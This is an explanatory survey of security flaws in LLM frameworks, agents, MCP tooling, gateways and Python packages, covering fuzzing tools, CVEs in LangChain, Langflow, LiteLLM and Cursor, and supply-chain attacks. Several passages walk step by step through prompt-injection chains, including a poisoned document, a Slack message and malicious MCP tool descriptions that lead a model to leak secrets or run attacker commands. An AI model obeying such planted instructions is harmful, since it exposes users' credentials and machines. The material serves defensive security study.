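A chain of calls to a dangerous function does not prove that an attacker can exploit it, because the code might check the input on the way or the attacker might not control what reaches the function. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025), a different team, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, ran LLMSmith on 20 popular open-source agents. Only 10 of the 342 flaws it reported were real.

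Their own tool, AgentFuzz, tests running agents. Ordinary fuzzers change a few bytes at a time, which rarely turns one sensible English request into another. AgentFuzz uses a language model to write the requests. In one agent, for example, a document search tool passed part of its input to eval, but only if the input contained a particular keyword. AgentFuzz finds a flaw like this as follows:

1. Search the source code for dangerous functions and the tools that lead to them.
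2. Show a language model the names of a tool's functions and have it write a request that should make the agent use that tool, such as a search that checks permissions.
3. Send the request and measure how close the agent came to the dangerous function.
4. If the agent chose another tool, reword the request. If it chose the right tool but stopped at a condition, such as the keyword, use a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the condition, and put that in the request.
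5. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, add a harmless command and check that it arrives.

AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, including AutoGPT and Langflow. It raised no false alarms, and the researchers exploited all 34 flaws. Finding each flaw took about two hours on average, and model fees were at most $6.90 per agent.

Fourteen of the attacks needed prompt injection to get past the model's refusals or the developers' instructions, while only five had to escape a sandbox. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers tended to rely on instructions to the model, even where a check in the code would have worked. For example, the developers of TaskWeaver, an agent that Microsoft maintains, told its planning model to reject any request with potential security risks. Such an instruction stops some attacks, but fairly simple prompt injections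 can defeat it.

The researchers calculate that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, but they counted only flaws that AgentFuzz or LLMSmith had found, so the figure excludes any that both tools missed. They also read the code at 83 places that AgentFuzz had dismissed and found one real flaw, which an attacker could trigger only by sending two messages in the same chat. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws across all 20 agents, though a single case is weak evidence for that estimate.

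He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked the tools very differently in *TaintP2X*. Of 35 known flaws, their own tool found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz only 7. AgentFuzz did badly partly because it has to run each program and often could not set one up automatically. Its creators had prepared each of their 20 agents by hand. AgentFuzz therefore seems better for examining a few agents closely, and static analysis for checking thousands.

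TaintP2X treats a model's output as untrusted, as older tools treat text from a web form, and traces it to functions that run code, open files, query databases or send requests. A language model then removes likely false alarms, such as cases where the developer hard-coded the whole prompt, so an attacker could not influence it. The tool reported 101 suspicious paths in 75 of 4,772 GitHub projects. Developers had confirmed only seven by publication, so it is unclear how many of the rest an attacker could use.

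*Agent Audit* (2026) describes a simpler static checker that gives each warning a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 if the warning concerns a function that the model can call as a tool, and at 0.55 otherwise. If the code appears to clean the input first, the checker multiplies the score by 0.2, which lowers a tool's score to 0.18. The checker follows data only within a single function, so it can miss flaws that span several.

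Requests can also make an agent use up its resources. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* used similar fuzzing to find such requests and reported 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 agents.

### Repairing model-mediated flaws

Ma and colleagues tested whether coding agents could repair these flaws. They combined the 41 model-mediated flaws they had identified with 75 other flaws in software for language models to make a dataset called LiLCVE. In 20 of the 41, the model writes code or an expression that a program then runs, and in another seven it writes a database query.

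The researchers gave the flaws to 20 combinations of coding agent and model. A repair counted only if it blocked several versions of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the model-mediated flaws, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws in the dataset. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41.

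Model-mediated flaws may be harder to repair partly because they need longer fixes. The developers' fixes changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other flaws. The gap in success rates also shrank when the researchers adjusted for agent, programming language, severity and year together, so other differences between the two sets may explain some of it. Newer models would probably repair more flaws of both kinds.

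The agents often put the check in the wrong place. In LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, the model could write a query that used SQLite's ATTACH command to create files on the server. One agent's repair rejected any query containing the word "attach", which also blocked harmless queries that used the word as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that allows or blocks each action as the database processes the query. This prevents an attacker from attaching a file, however the query is worded, and still allows ordinary reads.

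Another agent tried to stop ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, from displaying malicious HTML written by the model. The agent cleaned messages in the usual processing step, but messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that step. The developers' fix cleaned everything just before display.

### LangGrinch

CVE-2025-68664, mentioned earlier, is LangChain's most serious recent flaw. Cyata (2025), the security company that reported it, nicknamed it LangGrinch. When saving data that contained LangChain's reserved key, "lc", the functions dumps() and dumpd() failed to wrap the data to show that it was not a LangChain object. Exploiting the flaw did not require the model to write any code.

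An attacker could exploit the mistake through a document that the insurer's assistant reads:

1. Hidden instructions in the document lead the model to include the key "lc" in the extra information that accompanies its reply.
2. LangChain saves the reply, for instance to record the conversation or report the assistant's progress.
3. When LangChain loads the reply again, it mistakes that information for one of its own objects and builds the object it describes.

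LangChain had a type of object that stood for a secret. By default, the loader replaced each of these objects with the value of an environment variable, so an attacker who could see the loaded data could read API keys.

Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any of the assistant's replies. LangChain created objects only from classes on an approved list, and most of these were harmless to create. But one approved class, which connects to Amazon's model service, sent a web request as soon as LangChain created an object from it. The attacker could choose the address and have LangChain put a secret in the request. Keras had a similar problem because it trusted its own modules, one of which could turn off safe mode.

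The researcher hoped to achieve remote code execution but did not do so through loading alone. However, another approved class could hold a template that runs Python code if the application later fills it in. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3.

The mistake had been in LangChain, a popular and much-studied framework, for two and a half years. Cyata suggests that it was hard to spot because the saving functions lacked a check, but the damage happened during loading. LangChain's developers acknowledged the report within a day and published fixes less than three weeks later. They also stopped the loader from reading environment variables by default. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

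In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) described two other flaws in this family of software, both conventional. CVE-2026-34070 (severity 7.5) was a path traversal in the LangChain function that loads saved prompts. It allowed an attacker who could supply a prompt template to read other files on the server. CVE-2025-67644 (severity 7.3) was in LangGraph, a related framework for agents that work over many steps. LangGraph saves checkpoints so that an agent can resume its work, and an attacker could alter the database queries that look up those checkpoints. For the insurer, a checkpoint might contain a claims handler's conversation with the assistant.

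### Langflow's open doors

Langflow lets people build an application by connecting boxes on a screen into a flow. Each box is a component, such as a prompt, a model or a database search. Components are written in Python, and users can edit them or write their own, so Langflow has to accept and run code from its users.

One of Langflow's web addresses checks whether a user's code is valid. In 2023, LLMSmith showed that an attacker could use this check to run code, and the flaw became CVE-2023-40977. Python runs some parts of a function, such as the calculation of default values, when it executes the definition, even if nobody calls the function. Langflow checked code by executing its function definitions, so an attacker could hide a command in one.

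CVE-2025-3248 involved the same address, where anyone who could connect to Langflow could send code without logging in. Langflow 1.3.0 added a login requirement in the spring of 2025. On May 5, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. In January 2026, the Zero Day Initiative published CVE-2026-0768, in which the code check again ran commands from people who had not logged in.

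CVE-2026-33017, published in March 2026, affected a different address, which had to accept requests without a login. Langflow lets developers make a flow public so that visitors without an account can use it, for example as a chatbot on a company's website. But a request to start a public flow could also include a replacement for the stored flow, with the sender's own Python code in its components, and Langflow ran the replacement instead. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw the first attacks about 20 hours after the advisory appeared, before anyone had published exploit code.

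Langflow's developers also tried to stop public flows from running code by refusing any that contained certain components. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) reports that the list of forbidden components left out several agents that write and run code, including one that analyses spreadsheets. The flaw affected versions up to 1.10.1 and has a severity score of 8.1.

### Automatic login

Langflow had a setting, on by default, that logged in every visitor automatically so that people could try the software without creating an account. Each visitor got the rights of a superuser, who can do anything, so requiring a login gave little protection. A comment in the code warned that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments."

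Langflow's auto-login endpoint gave a superuser token, valid for a year, to anyone who could connect to the server and asked for one. IBM, which handles security reports for Langflow, treats this as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-9103, in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*. Langflow also accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page might have stolen a token when a Langflow user opened the page.

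Langflow's automatic login setting created a superuser account with a fixed, publicly known password. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, Langflow was supposed to delete this account when an operator turned the setting off, but it kept the account if anyone had ever used it. Automatic login counted as use, so the old password still worked on many servers whose operators thought they had secured them.

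Corgea's *Langflow* describes another flaw, CVE-2026-34046, in servers with automatic login turned off. These servers did not check who owned a flow, so any logged-in user who knew a flow's identifier could read, change or delete it. Some flows contained API keys in plain text.

In late October 2026, IBM announced four more flaws affecting every Langflow version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two are rated 9.8 for severity and can be exploited without an account, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). One of these two, CVE-2026-93680, lets an attacker bypass authentication. IBM describes one of the four flaws as an incomplete fix for an earlier automatic-login problem. CVE-2026-93680 fits that description best, although IBM does not explicitly link them in its bulletin.

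Public attack software already includes a module for CVE-2026-93680. The module connects to Langflow through MCP without a password and lists the available tools, but does not run code. Its author tested it on a server with automatic login turned on, and IBM has not said whether servers with that setting off are also vulnerable.

Langflow 1.13.0, released on October 22, fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. IBM offers no workaround. Version 1.12.8, released the same day for the older series, still has the flaws. By October 30, CISA had not listed either of the critical flaws as exploited, but it had listed six other Langflow flaws. Attackers have also used AI models to exploit Langflow.

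### Why is Langflow so hard to secure?

Like Ray, Langflow is designed to run its users' code, so anyone allowed to write a component can run Python. The server's security therefore depends on correctly identifying those users. In most web applications, a login flaw exposes data, but in Langflow it also lets an attacker run programs.

Langflow also receives code in many places, including the code check and public flows. LLMSmith's creators found that it could run code from an uploaded file, and IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* adds the settings for MCP servers. The developers have to protect each place separately, and a new feature can create another. One of the flaws announced in October was in an assistant that writes components for users. Someone with an ordinary account could make it produce a component that ran operating system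 commands on the server.

That flaw also shows how hard it is to separate users who share a server. If any of them can run unrestricted Python on it, they can probably read the others' files and passwords, so checking who owns a flow gives limited protection. Cloud providers also run code for strangers, but they isolate each customer's programs. Adding that much isolation to Langflow would make it slower and harder to use, and its users often want to install it with one command on a laptop.

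### Remedies and what they cost

Sandboxing is meant to limit the damage when harmful code runs. PandasAI, a tool that answers questions about tables of data, restricted the keywords and functions that the model's code could use. LLMSmith's creators escaped these restrictions through links built into Python objects, which can lead from an ordinary piece of text to functions the developers meant to block. LlamaIndex's developers also restricted the code that one of their features would run, but the same researchers bypassed the restrictions through a third-party library.

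Running the code in a container is safer. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran each piece of code in a separate Docker container, which prevented LLMSmith's attacks but made the agent much slower. However, an earlier flaw had let attackers escape the container by overwriting its configuration file. A container also does not protect what is inside it, so if the agent keeps its API key there, an attacker can steal the key without escaping.

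Two of the 51 applications that LLMSmith tested ran the model's code in the user's own browser, so attackers could run code only on their own computers. But the browser first has to download a version of Python, which can be very slow, and many Python libraries do not work there. Other developers use a commercial cloud sandbox, which keeps the code off their own servers, but they have to pay for it and might have to send customers' data to another company.

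Allow-lists work well when the program needs only a narrow range of inputs. In BiSheng, another application that AgentFuzz tested, the developers let only specific numeric values reach eval, and the researchers found no way around this. However, allow-lists prevent users from doing anything the developers did not plan for, and developers must also know what each item on the list can do, as LangGrinch shows. Lists of forbidden items restrict users less but tend to have gaps, as Langflow's did.

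Authentication by default would have stopped most of the attacks on Langflow that needed no account. Existing users need to prepare an account for password login before they upgrade to a version with this default. Langflow's documentation warns locked-out users not to reinstall the software, because they could permanently lose their flows. Passwords protect much less against flaws exploited through the model, because the attacker may be a legitimate user or an outsider whose letter the assistant reads for a claims handler.

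Developers can also remove the feature that runs code, as LangChain's developers did in its mathematics chain. The chain still does calculations, but attackers can no longer use it to run arbitrary Python. Removing the feature is harder for a tool like PandasAI, whose users want it to write and run new analyses. LangChain and LlamaIndex kept some of their code-running features and added warnings, leaving application developers to decide whether to use them.

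Limiting permissions removes the least functionality. LLMSmith's creators gained full administrator rights on four of the applications they attacked. Two were already running with those rights, and the other two had badly set file permissions. Few web applications need administrator rights, so the developers could have removed them without users noticing. The insurer could give its assistant a database account that can read claims but not change them, although claims handlers would then have to update records themselves.

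## Agent tools, gateways and poisoned packages, from 2024

Developers who built an application with LangChain or Langflow usually chose its tools themselves and could read the tools' code. This changed after Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. With MCP, users can connect an assistant to tools that somebody else wrote, often by copying a few lines into a settings file.

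### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches an inbox. An MCP client is the part of an assistant that connects to servers. If the insurer connected its document assistant to a server for email, a search would work like this:

1. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, its parameters and a description in ordinary English, such as "Finds messages from a customer."
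3. The assistant adds the descriptions to the prompt so that the model can choose between tools.
4. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

A local server runs on the user's computer. The client starts it with a command from the settings file, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the channels that command-line programs use for text. The server usually has the same access to files as the user. A remote server receives messages over the web, so it has to check who is connecting.

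### Commands, logins and tool descriptions

Some MCP software runs commands that it should not accept. The LiteLLM gateway, which can connect to MCP servers for its users, had a feature for testing new connections. A user could replace the command that starts a local server with any other command, and the gateway would run it. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7, and CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in June 2026, according to the security company Penligent. The attacker needed a login, but *When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius* describes how the security company Horizon3.ai bypassed this requirement by combining the flaw with another in Starlette, a Python web library.

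Other MCP software fails to check who is connecting. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted both LiteLLM keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub, which it was supposed to pass on for the service to check. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports for Wiz that LiteLLM treated any key it did not recognize as one of these tokens and opened a session, even if the key was a single made-up character.

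The intruder could then use the tools on any MCP server that the operator had opened to all users. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for connections it described as low-risk, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. An insurer's knowledge base might include its rules for spotting fraud. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways on the internet and later saw attackers exploit it. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 and lists version 1.84.0 as the fix.

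Both of these are conventional flaws, but an attack through a tool's description needs no mistake in the code, because the server's author writes the description and the assistant puts it in the prompt. A malicious author could describe a currency converter accurately, then add that the model must first read a certain file and include its contents as a parameter. This text is in the model's prompt even if the user never uses the converter, while the user may see only the tool's name. Chu notes that an agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. Gasmi and colleagues added unauthorized tools in all three set-ups they tested, but they did not measure attacks through descriptions separately.

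### Function calling and MCP compared

Before MCP, most developers used function calling, in which the application lists its tools in each request to the model and runs them itself. Gasmi and colleagues compared function calling with MCP in 2025, using 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. They built finance and healthcare agents with default settings, gave both versions equivalent tools and ran each scenario three times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each attack had succeeded. Its verdicts agreed well with human experts' on a sample of 300 cases.

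The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. A composed attack combines two techniques, such as a prompt injection meant to stop the agent from checking its input, followed by a forged parameter.

| Type of attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Attacks on the software, such as forged parameters or added tools | 88.0% | 57% |
| Attacks through the model, such as prompt injection | 59% | 68.3% |
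| Simple attacks | 56% | 60% |
| Composed attacks | 70% | 51.3% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute MCP's advantage against software attacks to its separate server, because an attacker has to compromise both the server and the agent. They think MCP did worse against prompt injection because it passes more text to the model.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Elsewhere the paper reports that simple attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with function calling and 38.7% with MCP, which reverses the table's order. The gap for attacks on the software is much larger, but some of those attacks require the attacker to already be able to alter messages between the application and the model.

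The paper's most striking result is that chained attacks, which go through several parts of the agent in turn, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. With function calling on Microsoft's cloud, success rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula for a chain of k steps,

ASR = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_k

where ASR is the attack success rate and P_i is the probability that step i works if the earlier steps did. Adding a step can only lower the result or leave it unchanged. Five steps that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 59% of the time, and a total of 95% would require about 99% at each step. Either the longer chains used much easier steps or the published rates measure something else, such as the success of the last step once the others have worked. They are not good evidence that long attacks nearly always succeed.

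### Should a settings file be able to start programs?

An MCP client starts a local server by running whatever command the settings contain. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that this was a design flaw in Anthropic's official MCP libraries. The libraries did not restrict the command, and they ran it even if it did not start a working server. Every developer who built on them inherited the risk, so OX Security wanted Anthropic to fix it in the libraries. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for keeping untrusted input out of the command.

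The two sides agreed about what the software did. As with Ray's job interface, they disagreed about who should be responsible for the consequences.

Anthropic's position is reasonable when users write their own settings, since anyone who can edit the settings file can probably already run programs on the computer. A list of permitted commands would not help much, because many local servers are Python programs and the list would have to include Python, which can run any code.

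The position is weaker when the command comes from someone other than the machine's owner. LiteLLM's test feature took the command from a web request, so every user of the gateway could change a setting intended for the owner. LiteLLM's developers could fix that without any change to MCP, but other developers who make the same mistake each have to find and fix it themselves.

### A coding assistant that changed its own settings

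A coding assistant reads and edits a program's files and can run commands on the developer's computer. In 2025, Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak, found that an outsider could take over the computers of people who used Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in assistant. The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, worked as follows:

1. The attacker posts a message in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the victim's assistant can read through MCP.
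2. The victim asks the assistant to summarize the channel. Instructions in the message lead the model to write a new MCP settings file that contains the attacker's command. This step is the prompt injection.
3. Cursor saves the file without asking the victim. It required approval for changes to an existing settings file of this kind, but not for creating a new one. This missing check is a conventional flaw.
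4. Cursor starts the "server" listed in the new file and so runs the attacker's command. This is also conventional, because Cursor trusted a file without checking who had written it.

The attack needed both a conventional flaw, the missing check, and prompt injection. The prompt injection let somebody who could only post in Slack create a file on the victim's computer, and the missing check meant the victim had no chance to refuse it. Cursor 1.3.9 fixed the conventional flaw, which was enough to stop the attack even though the model could still follow the injected instructions.

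### Why attackers want a gateway

Shriki looked at what an intruder could do with a gateway besides run up a large bill on the company's keys. Wiz, which sells cloud security, finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it examines. Of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, about 295 (9.6%) either required no login or accepted the default master key.

LiteLLM treated every visitor to a gateway without a login as an administrator. Administrators can write guardrails, small Python programs that check each prompt, and LiteLLM ran these with full rights over the machine, so anyone who found an open gateway could run code on it. An administrator can also make the gateway forward requests to any address, which may expose the credentials of its cloud account. This feature has no CVE or fix because it does not count as a vulnerability, so operators have to control who becomes an administrator.

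A gateway also passes the model's replies back to the application, and an attacker who controls the gateway can change them on the way. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code acts on tool requests in the replies it receives, and it cannot verify whether the model or the gateway wrote them. The attacker can therefore insert a request to run a command on a developer's laptop. Unlike prompt injection, this attack does not require tricking the model.

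Obsidian Security found three flaws that together let an ordinary user of the gateway become an administrator and run code on it. The combination has a severity of 9.9. The flaws make one of Gasmi and colleagues' assumptions more realistic, because an attacker who has taken over a gateway can alter messages between an application and its model.

### The LiteLLM flaws reported in October 2026

On October 13, 2026, the security company Check Point described two more flaws that let an ordinary user take over LiteLLM. Neither depends on a model, and an engineer at another company called them "familiar application security failures" (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*).

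CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check. LiteLLM has a web address for changing the gateway's settings, which only administrators should be able to use, but it accepted changes from anyone with an account. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) lists what an attacker could do with it:

- Run code by making the gateway load a Python file of the attacker's choice.
- Read files on the server by entering a file's location as that of the company logo, then requesting the logo.
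- Take over an administrator's account by replacing its username and password.

If the insurer gave each claims handler a key to the gateway, a thief would have needed only one of those keys.

CVE-2026-59823 was a server-side request forgery vulnerability. A user could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another address, which could expose the company's keys for its AI providers.

LiteLLM's developers had trouble eliminating this kind of flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) describes one in the much older version 1.38.10, where users could name the destination in a chat request. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes another, in which LiteLLM's checks missed addresses nested deeper inside a request. The developers fixed the second flaw in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2.

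Check Point reports that version 1.83.9 fixes both flaws it found, but OSV lists the missing permission check as fixed in 1.83.0, which came out in March. Many operators evidently had not updated by the autumn. 三村 (2026), in *LiteLLMの脆弱性*, reported in early September that the security company Zenity Labs had seen attackers trying to exploit LiteLLM.

The most recent flaw, CVE-2026-145672, is more serious because it requires no account. According to OffSeq's entry, published on December 6, anyone who can connect to the gateway can read files. The flaw has the maximum severity of 10, and each affected release series has a fix.

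### Packages altered by attackers

All the flaws above were accidents, but attackers can also add malicious code to a package developers already trust. Most Python developers download packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI) using an installer such as pip, which also downloads any other packages the chosen one depends on.

An attack on PyTorch in December 2022 exploited this. PyTorch's developers publish a test version every night, which at the time depended on a package called torchtriton. They kept torchtriton on their own server, but nobody had registered the name on PyPI. An attacker registered it and uploaded a malicious package, which pip installed instead of the real one. People who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 received a program that could copy files from their home folders, including the SSH keys they used to log in to other machines. The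 regular releases were not affected. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for running YOLO image recognition models. PyPI analysed the attack the following week. The attackers proposed a change to the project on GitHub and hid a command in the branch name. The project's automated workflow ran the command, which let the attackers tamper with files that the workflow reused when building releases. As a result, two official releases contained a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the published source code. A few days later, the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to upload two more malicious releases.

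### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

Before the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a group called TeamPCP had compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically before each release, and LiteLLM believes this is how its PyPI publishing token was stolen. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through several other targets, including the security company Checkmarx. Credentials stolen from one target could give the group access to another.

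According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords, and cloud and Kubernetes credentials, then sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

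In version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, the malware was in the gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even if the victim never used LiteLLM. But the malware started another copy of Python, which read the file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of resources.

This mistake exposed the attack by crashing a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the discovery. The attackers tried to suppress the news. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and somebody using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

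Reports differ on how long the packages were available. Writing for LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because 40 minutes would mean PyPI had blocked the packages by 11:20, half an hour before FutureSearch noticed anything.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or around 258,000 times in two and a half hours, so nearly half of the installations must have accepted the newest version automatically. The number of victims is unknown because automated systems often download the same package many times.

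Whether someone was affected depended mainly on how they had installed LiteLLM. The official Docker image pinned its packages to specific versions, so companies that ran the gateway from it were safe. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe. But a developer who installed an agent framework that day could have received the malware without knowing that the framework used LiteLLM.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace all their credentials and either go back to version 1.82.6 or earlier or wait for a newer release that it had checked. But all those older versions contained CVE-2026-35029. Users who went back to one and stayed there avoided the malware but remained open to the attacks that Zenity Labs saw in September.

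### What signing and provenance records would have prevented

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a particular key approved a file. A provenance record, which PyPI calls an attestation, is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Neither helps unless the user or the installer checks it.

The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, and the malicious code was never in the project's public source code. A user who required a provenance record from LiteLLM's normal build process would have rejected both versions. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for this, only after the attack, so a missing record probably would not have looked suspicious in March.

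Trusted Publishers might also have prevented the theft. A PyPI token works until someone revokes it, whereas a Trusted Publisher receives a new, short-lived credential for each release. This would not help if the compromised scanner ran in the step that publishes the package, because the malware could use the new credential immediately. PyPI therefore suggests that a person approve each release, and LiteLLM has since separated the parts of its release process.

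The Ultralytics attack shows that malicious packages can have genuine provenance records. The first two malicious releases had them because they came from the project's own build process. The records helped investigators find out what had happened but gave users no reason to reject the packages. The attackers uploaded the later two releases with a stolen token. Those releases had no provenance records, so a check would have exposed them.

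Some developers also use a lock file, which lists each package's exact version and a checksum of its contents. A lock file made before the attack would have kept out the fake torchtriton, because its checksum was different. It would also have kept a LiteLLM user on the old version, unless they updated the lock file on the morning of March 24. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* points out that PyPI had accepted the malicious version as a legitimate upload, so the checksum would have matched.

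Listing a package's version without its checksum gives less protection than listing both, because someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July 2026 announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. PyPI knew of no attacks using this method.

LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which would help users notice a replaced image. Signing would not have helped in March, because the attackers did not tamper with the images.

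A simpler precaution, setting installers to ignore any package published in the last few days, would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI recommends this delay because somebody has often found the malware by the time it ends. The delay also holds back urgent fixes, such as those for LiteLLM's own flaws, unless the user makes an exception. And it works only if other people install new versions sooner, as FutureSearch did.

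## How people chose and tested audit targets, from 2023

Nobody can examine all the software described so far, so which flaws become public depends partly on where people look. Early surveys of LLM software mostly covered whatever was popular.

### Scoring popular projects

In June 2023, Rezilion, which sold software supply chain security products, scored the 50 most popular open-source projects built around language models. It measured popularity by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. According to Security Boulevard's *The Risk of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), the projects had an average of 15,909 stars and an average age of less than four months. SiliconANGLE's *Security threats of AI large language models are mounting* (2023) adds that Rezilion selected recently created projects with 3,000 stars.

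Rezilion used Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Scorecard mostly checks how the developers work, such as whether a second person reviews new code, rather than trying to break the program. It gives a score from 0 to 10. The projects averaged 4.6, and Auto-GPT, the most popular with over 140,000 stars, scored 3.7.

Some of the warnings concerned real dangers. Many projects had automated workflows that wrote secrets to logs or used text from strangers without checking it. Eighteen months later, attackers exploited unchecked text to get into Ultralytics by hiding a command in a branch name.

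Rezilion had expected popular projects to follow better practices, but found that the more popular a project was, the lower it scored. Every project in the sample was young, and many scored badly for that reason, so the result does not show that popularity makes developers careless. A team whose project gained 140,000 stars in under three months had hardly any time to set up the practices that Scorecard checks for.

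A total score can also hide important details. OpenSSF does not intend Scorecard as a definitive report, and suggests that users check for the specific practices they need instead of relying on the score out of 10.

Holistic AI's *LibVulnWatch*, a public ranking from 2025, has the same problem. It rates 20 AI libraries on licensing, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulatory compliance, then averages the five ratings into a "Trust Score". LangChain gets 5 for licensing and 1 for security, while vLLM gets 4 and 2, and both score 2.2 overall. The average gives licensing as much weight as security, although a licence does not protect a library from attack.

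Holistic AI gave SGLang and vLLM the same five ratings, although SGLang still had the ShadowMQ flaw and vLLM had by then made an engine without it the default. Holistic AI states that lower scores mean lower risk, but it gives the permissive MIT licence a 4 or 5 and one proprietary licence a 1, so higher scores are probably better. It also reports up to 19 new risks per library, but these could include licensing and paperwork problems as well as flaws in code.

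### The Ada Logics audit

An audit that began in late 2024 added human reviewers and covered 25 AI projects. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, paid for it. The security company Ada Logics carried it out with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organizes such audits. The auditors, Korczynski and Korczynski, chose projects based on their GitHub stars and activity and their relevance to people developing AI software.

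| Type | Projects |
|---|---|
| Training tools | Accelerate, Autotrain Advanced, Datatrove, Diffusers, MMDetection, PEFT, Ray, Safetensors |
| Programs for running language models | GPT4All, llama.cpp, Ollama |
| Applications | chatgpt-web, stable-diffusion-webui, text-generation-webui |
| Orchestration frameworks | LangChain, LlamaIndex |
| Agents | AgentGPT, AutoGPT |
| One of each | Transformers (model toolkit), Evaluate (model evaluation), Kubeflow (compute management), gpt-engineer (coding assistant), Flowise (application builder), LangServe (model serving), PrivateGPT (questions about one's own documents) |

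The 25 projects ranged from 1,900 stars for chatgpt-web to 172,000 for AutoGPT. Eight came from Hugging Face, so one company's habits could affect almost a third of the results.

Most of the projects lacked basic precautions. Nineteen ran no static analysis for security, and only one ran it on every change. Two had fuzz tests but did not run them continuously. Sixteen had no security policy, so anyone who found a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately.

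Twenty projects depended on packages with known vulnerabilities, and five of them had 100 or more such dependencies. A vulnerable package is usually dangerous only if the project uses the faulty part in a way that an attacker can reach, so the risk is lower than these counts suggest. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable packages appeared only in example code. The auditors argue that these packages still matter because attackers also target developers, who run example code.

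Eleven projects used a tool that proposes an update whenever a dependency has a new version. The auditors favour these tools because they shorten the time a project spends on a vulnerable version. But such a tool could have proposed the malicious LiteLLM release on the day of the attack, which is another reason to wait a few days before accepting updates.

None of the projects consistently met the auditors' standard for code review, which requires approval from two maintainers who did not work on the change. That standard is demanding for a small volunteer team, but it is more worrying that many projects accepted changes nobody had reviewed.

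Thirteen of the projects had received CVEs in the previous two years. The auditors looked for earlier security work on the other 12 and found none. A project without CVEs may therefore simply not have been examined, so CVE counts can mislead people who use them to choose software.

### Four hours per project

Before reading a project's code, the auditors asked what the software was for, who would use it and how they would deploy it. They also asked how far the software should trust its users, and which parts received input from outsiders. The answers help an auditor decide where to spend limited time. With the insurer's document assistant, for example, the claims handlers are employees but the letters come from strangers, so an auditor might start with the code that processes letters.

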